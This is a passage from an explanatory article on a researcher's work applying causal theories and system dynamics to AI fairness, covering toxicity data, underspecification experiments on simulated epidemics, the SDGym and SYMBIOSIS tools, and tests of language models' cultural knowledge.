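This work is useful but much more modest than what the 2020 papers proposed. Jigsaw had already decided to build a toxicity classifier, and it used SCOUTS's data to prepare and evaluate new versions. The published accounts do not mention anyone asking the targets of online abuse what problem needed solving, and a lexicon contains no causal theories. Klu and Sethi accept that crowdsourcing alone does not bring in many perspectives, and suggest that the groups concerned should help govern data about themselves. Martin also recognised that the Perspective work came late in development, and wrote that SCOUTS would now concentrate on problem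 understanding. He headed the team, but the Google accounts do not credit him with a specific part in the Perspective project, and he is not an author of the TIDAL paper.

According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Perspective will close after 31 December 2026 because advances in AI have reduced demand for a separate tool of this kind. Outside researchers will then no longer be able to test how the service treats identity terms.

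## Later research on putting causal knowledge into software and models

In autumn 2023, Martin released two papers on how developers could use a causal theory once they had one. Neither involved a workshop. He wrote one with David Kinney, his co-organiser of the Santa Fe working group, and the other with Emmanuel Klu, Sameer Sethi and DJ Passey of the University of North Carolina.

### Training a classifier on feedback loops

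A neural network learns by adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs match a set of examples. It can often do this in several ways, some of which rely on coincidences in the examples. A network trained on one hospital's X-rays might learn to recognise a mark left by the machine used for the sickest patients, and then do badly at the next hospital. Researchers call this problem underspecification, because the training examples don't determine which pattern the network should learn.

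In *Loop Polarity Analysis to Avoid Underspecification in Deep Learning* (2023), Martin and Kinney asked whether developers could reduce underspecification by arranging data according to a causal theory. Its original title was *Causal Theories and Structural Data Representations for Improving Out-of-Distribution Classification*, where "out-of-distribution" means unlike the training data.

They tested the idea on simulated epidemics. Their model has three stocks: people who can catch the disease, people who have it and people who have recovered. The number of infected people, I, changes at the rate

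dI/dt = βIS/N − γI − μI

where S is the number who can still catch the disease, N the population, β the average number of contacts per time step, γ the recovery rate and μ the death rate. In words, the change equals new infections minus recoveries and deaths among the infected.

The network had to judge the polarity of the infection loop over three time steps, which is

polarity = the sign of (second change − first change) / total change

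If infections go from 100 to 120 to 150, the changes are 20 and 30, so the result is 10/50. The positive result means the epidemic is speeding up. If infections go from 100 to 120 to 130, the result is −10/30, which means growth is slowing. Health officials need to know which is happening because accelerating growth calls for more resources immediately.

Martin and Kinney divided the epidemic into six processes: births, new infections, recoveries, and deaths in each of the three groups. They calculated the polarity of each process and trained one network on those six signs. They trained another on the raw counts of all three groups at each of the three steps. Both networks trained on 100 simulated epidemics and were tested on new ones with the same equations but very different rates. Contacts averaged 5 per step in training and about 15 in the test, where average birth and death rates were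 also 100 times higher.

On the unfamiliar epidemics, the network trained on signs was right 74.5% of the time, while the one trained on raw counts was right 49.7%, about as good as guessing.

This large difference is weaker evidence about robustness than it seems, because the network with raw counts also did much worse in training and so had never learned the pattern properly. Martin and Kinney acknowledge that the signs were probably just easier to learn from. They also point out that the right answer can be calculated from the raw counts, because the formula above needs only the three infection figures. A developer who knew the formula would not need a network for this task.

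To calculate the six signs, the method also needs the rates of contact, recovery, birth and death, which a health agency wouldn't have. A separate network estimated these rates well for epidemics like those in training, but for unfamiliar ones Martin and Kinney used the true rates from their simulation. They planned to try real data later.

The causal theory in this experiment came from epidemiology. For other problems, Martin and Kinney recommend that developers also seek theories from stakeholders, especially when deciding how to represent data. They cite the biased health care algorithm as a case where missing causal knowledge did harm, but rearranging its input data would not have been enough, because the designers had chosen the wrong thing to predict.

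### SDGym

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent tries actions in a simulated environment, receives a numerical reward for each, and gradually learns to favour the actions that earn more. Its behaviour therefore depends heavily on the environment, which designers often make too simple. As a result, an agent may seem fair in simulation but behave badly in a real society.

In *SDGym*, Klu, Sethi and colleagues (2023) proposed using system dynamics models as environments for reinforcement learning. Modellers had already built many such models, and communities could help build more through CBSD. SDGym is free software that turns these models into environments. A developer supplies a stock and flow model and chooses which variables the agent may see and change. At each time step, the agent sets the variables it controls, the software runs the model forward, and the agent receives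 the new values and a reward.

Human modellers usually choose a simulation's settings at the start, perhaps pausing a few times to adjust them. An agent can change its policy at every step, which might reveal strategies that people would not have the patience to find.

For a demonstration, Klu and colleagues took an existing model of electric car adoption in Norway over ten years. It included taxes, car prices, charging stations and the worries of the oil industry. They gave the agent control of nine variables and rewarded it for increasing the electric share of cars:

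electric share = 100 × electric cars / (electric cars + petrol cars)

If 20 electric and 80 petrol cars become 30 and 90, the electric share rises from 20% to 25% and the agent earns 5 points. A reward based only on the number of electric cars would have let the agent succeed even if petrol cars multiplied too.

After 100 training runs, the agent did better than an untrained one, though not consistently. Klu and colleagues expected more training to fix the inconsistency. They published charts of the two fleets but no overall score, and described their choice of actions and rewards as simplistic. They called the agent's changing strategy an improvement on human practice, but did not test it against a human modeller or the optimisation methods that system dynamics specialists already use.

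A more basic limitation is that the agent can change constants, such as a price, but not the model's causal links, because changing the structure would make learning unstable. The causal theory behind the health care algorithm was wrong in its structure. An agent trained in a model built on that theory couldn't correct the error and would learn to act on it efficiently.

Someone also has to choose the reward, and that choice is a form of problem formulation. Klu and colleagues call community-built models "critical" to fairness and safety, but they do not describe the Norwegian model as community-built.

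### SYMBIOSIS

By 2025, language models offered a possible way to help people like the product manager who had found system dynamics too hard to use. These models learn from large collections of text to produce text of their own. In *SYMBIOSIS*, Sethi, Martin and Klu describe a platform that uses language models to explain system dynamics models in ordinary words.

They began by writing software to extract models and research papers from public databases and convert them into searchable records. A classifier then labelled each paper with the United Nations Sustainable Development Goals it concerned, such as clean water or good health. Google's language model Gemini suggested names for narrower topics and listed the variables, arrows, plus and minus signs, and loops in pictures of causal loop diagrams.

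Users can search this collection and ask a "co-pilot", which also runs on Gemini, what a diagram means. The co-pilot can also turn a user's description of a problem, in their own words, into a new model. The intended users include community members as well as developers.

Only the classifier has published scores. Its precision was 0.86, so 86% of the labels it gave were correct. Its recall was 0.67, so it missed about a third of the labels it should have given. These combine into an F1 score of 0.75. The three researchers blamed the classifier's errors on gaps and mistakes in the training labels, which had been produced by keyword searches.

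They gave the co-pilot only "cursory tests" and reported no trial with community members or product managers. They also reported no score for the diagram reader, but thought a smaller model trained for the task would probably do better. They had asked Gemini to locate each element in the picture as part of its reasoning, but could not verify that it had done so.

A single wrong sign can reverse an explanation. In the health diagnostics study, the loop linking missed cases to lost trust is balancing and has one minus sign. If the software misread that sign as a plus, the loop would become reinforcing, and the co-pilot's explanation might be that missed cancers bring more people to the clinic. The platform is for non-specialists, who may miss a mistake that a specialist would notice.

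Its uses for community members and developers are also somewhat in tension. Community members could use it to express their own theories, as Martin had wanted since 2019. Developers could use it to explore "existing community knowledge" without first learning the notation, and some might then feel no need to meet the community. The collection comes from published research, so a model can appear there without any contribution from the people it describes.

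### Testing cultural knowledge

A language model needs to know a good deal about society to explain it to developers. *Towards Geo-Culturally Grounded LLM Generations* (Lertvittayakumjorn, Kinney et al., 2025) tested whether outside sources could improve what language models know about national cultures. Martin and Prabhakaran wrote it with Piyawat Lertvittayakumjorn and Sunipa Dev, both of Google, and others. It appeared at ACL, a leading conference on language technology. The paper concerns facts and customs, not causal theories, but it provides the best experimental evidence in Martin's later work on what written sources can and cannot supply.

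The researchers compared ordinary language models with models that received extra text in one of two ways:

- With a knowledge base, software looked up the five most relevant entries in a collection of about 468,000 and added them to the question. In a "selective" version, the language model first discarded entries it judged irrelevant.
- With web search, a Google service turned the question into a search and gave the model text from the results.

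The knowledge base combined Wikipedia summaries, names of foods, landmarks and art forms, descriptions of customs from TikTok and Reddit, and a list of stereotypes labelled as such. The researchers tried it with small versions of Gemini, OpenAI's GPT and OLMo, an open model. Web search was available only for Gemini.

One benchmark, BLEnD, had about 34,000 multiple-choice questions on everyday life in ten countries. Gemini did best with web search. On questions about Ethiopia, web search raised its accuracy from 60.3% to 74.2%, while the best knowledge base setting reached 62.9%. Without search, Gemini chose Real Madrid as Ethiopia's most popular sports team. With search, it chose the correct option, "coffee", short for the Ethiopian Coffee club.

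The knowledge base was less reliable. With its best setting, the three models together answered 80.5% of the BLEnD questions correctly, not significantly more than with no outside text. It did help on NormAd, a set of about 2,600 short stories in which the model must judge whether someone's behaviour is acceptable in a given country. Even there, the retrieved text often matched only the country or only the situation. The knowledge base also had large gaps, and a quarter of its entries on customs were about the United States.

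Another test measured stereotyping with about 4,600 questions, each of which described a person with a word such as "fighter" and asked the model to pick a nationality. The only correct response was that it was unsure. Ordinary Gemini did best, and web search made it choose the stereotype much more often. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues suggest that text from the web can make stereotypes look like facts.

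They then tested longer pieces of writing by asking nine people from each of the ten countries to judge stories set there, such as one about guests arriving for dinner at an acceptable time. For each of ten prompts, the evaluators compared a story from ordinary Gemini with one that used the knowledge base and one that used web search, without knowing which was which. They rated how culturally informed each story was from 0 to 4, giving 2,700 ratings.

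Neither source of extra text made a significant difference (p = 0.827). The study was large enough to have a 99.8% chance of detecting a fairly modest effect, so the negative result deserves some weight. But web search sometimes led Gemini to summarise a topic instead of telling a story, and evaluators marked it down for this. Its scores may reflect poor storytelling as well as a lack of cultural understanding.

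Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues conclude that knowing facts about a culture differs from "cultural fluency", the ability to write like someone who has lived in it. All the tests were in English, and larger or newer models might do better. Still, the results suggest that quiz scores are not a reliable way to judge a model's understanding of a community.

### Can a language model replace the participants?

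In his August 2025 conference slides, Martin argued that AI could help many more people use system dynamics in their daily work, "if we're careful". He wanted it to teach people while they worked on their own problems, and called its capabilities "the means, not the end". He also reminded specialists that group model building is "the backbone of the practice". *SYMBIOSIS* similarly presents the software as a way for people with local knowledge to take part.

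Martin had practical reasons to accept some help from AI. One slide referred to seven years of effort to build people's skills in the method. Another quoted the system dynamics specialist Barry Richmond, who asked in 1993 how the field could pass on its methods in much less time than a master's degree or doctorate takes. Martin called this "the billion dollar question".

A language model could also improve the developers' own first attempt at a causal theory. Martin's slides include a diagram of the causes that the designers of the health care algorithm left out, among them the racial wealth gap. Researchers have written about all of these causes, so a current language model could probably list them in seconds. Such a list might have made the designers reconsider their use of spending.

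It is much less likely to supply information that nobody has written down, such as the effect of one clinic's opening hours. A plausible list could also make developers overconfident, particularly if it repeats common beliefs about a group as though they were causes. A useful test would give the co-pilot the same problem as the participants in the health diagnostics study and compare the two models. Martin and his co-authors have not published such a comparison, and no 2026 publication has been firmly identified as his.

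Even a good match would leave out part of what those participants did, because they also changed the organisers' original question. A language model might suggest the same change, but it has no stake in the outcome, and a product team can ignore it. People who live with the problem can keep objecting, or refuse to hand over their data, as the Māori speakers did with their recordings.
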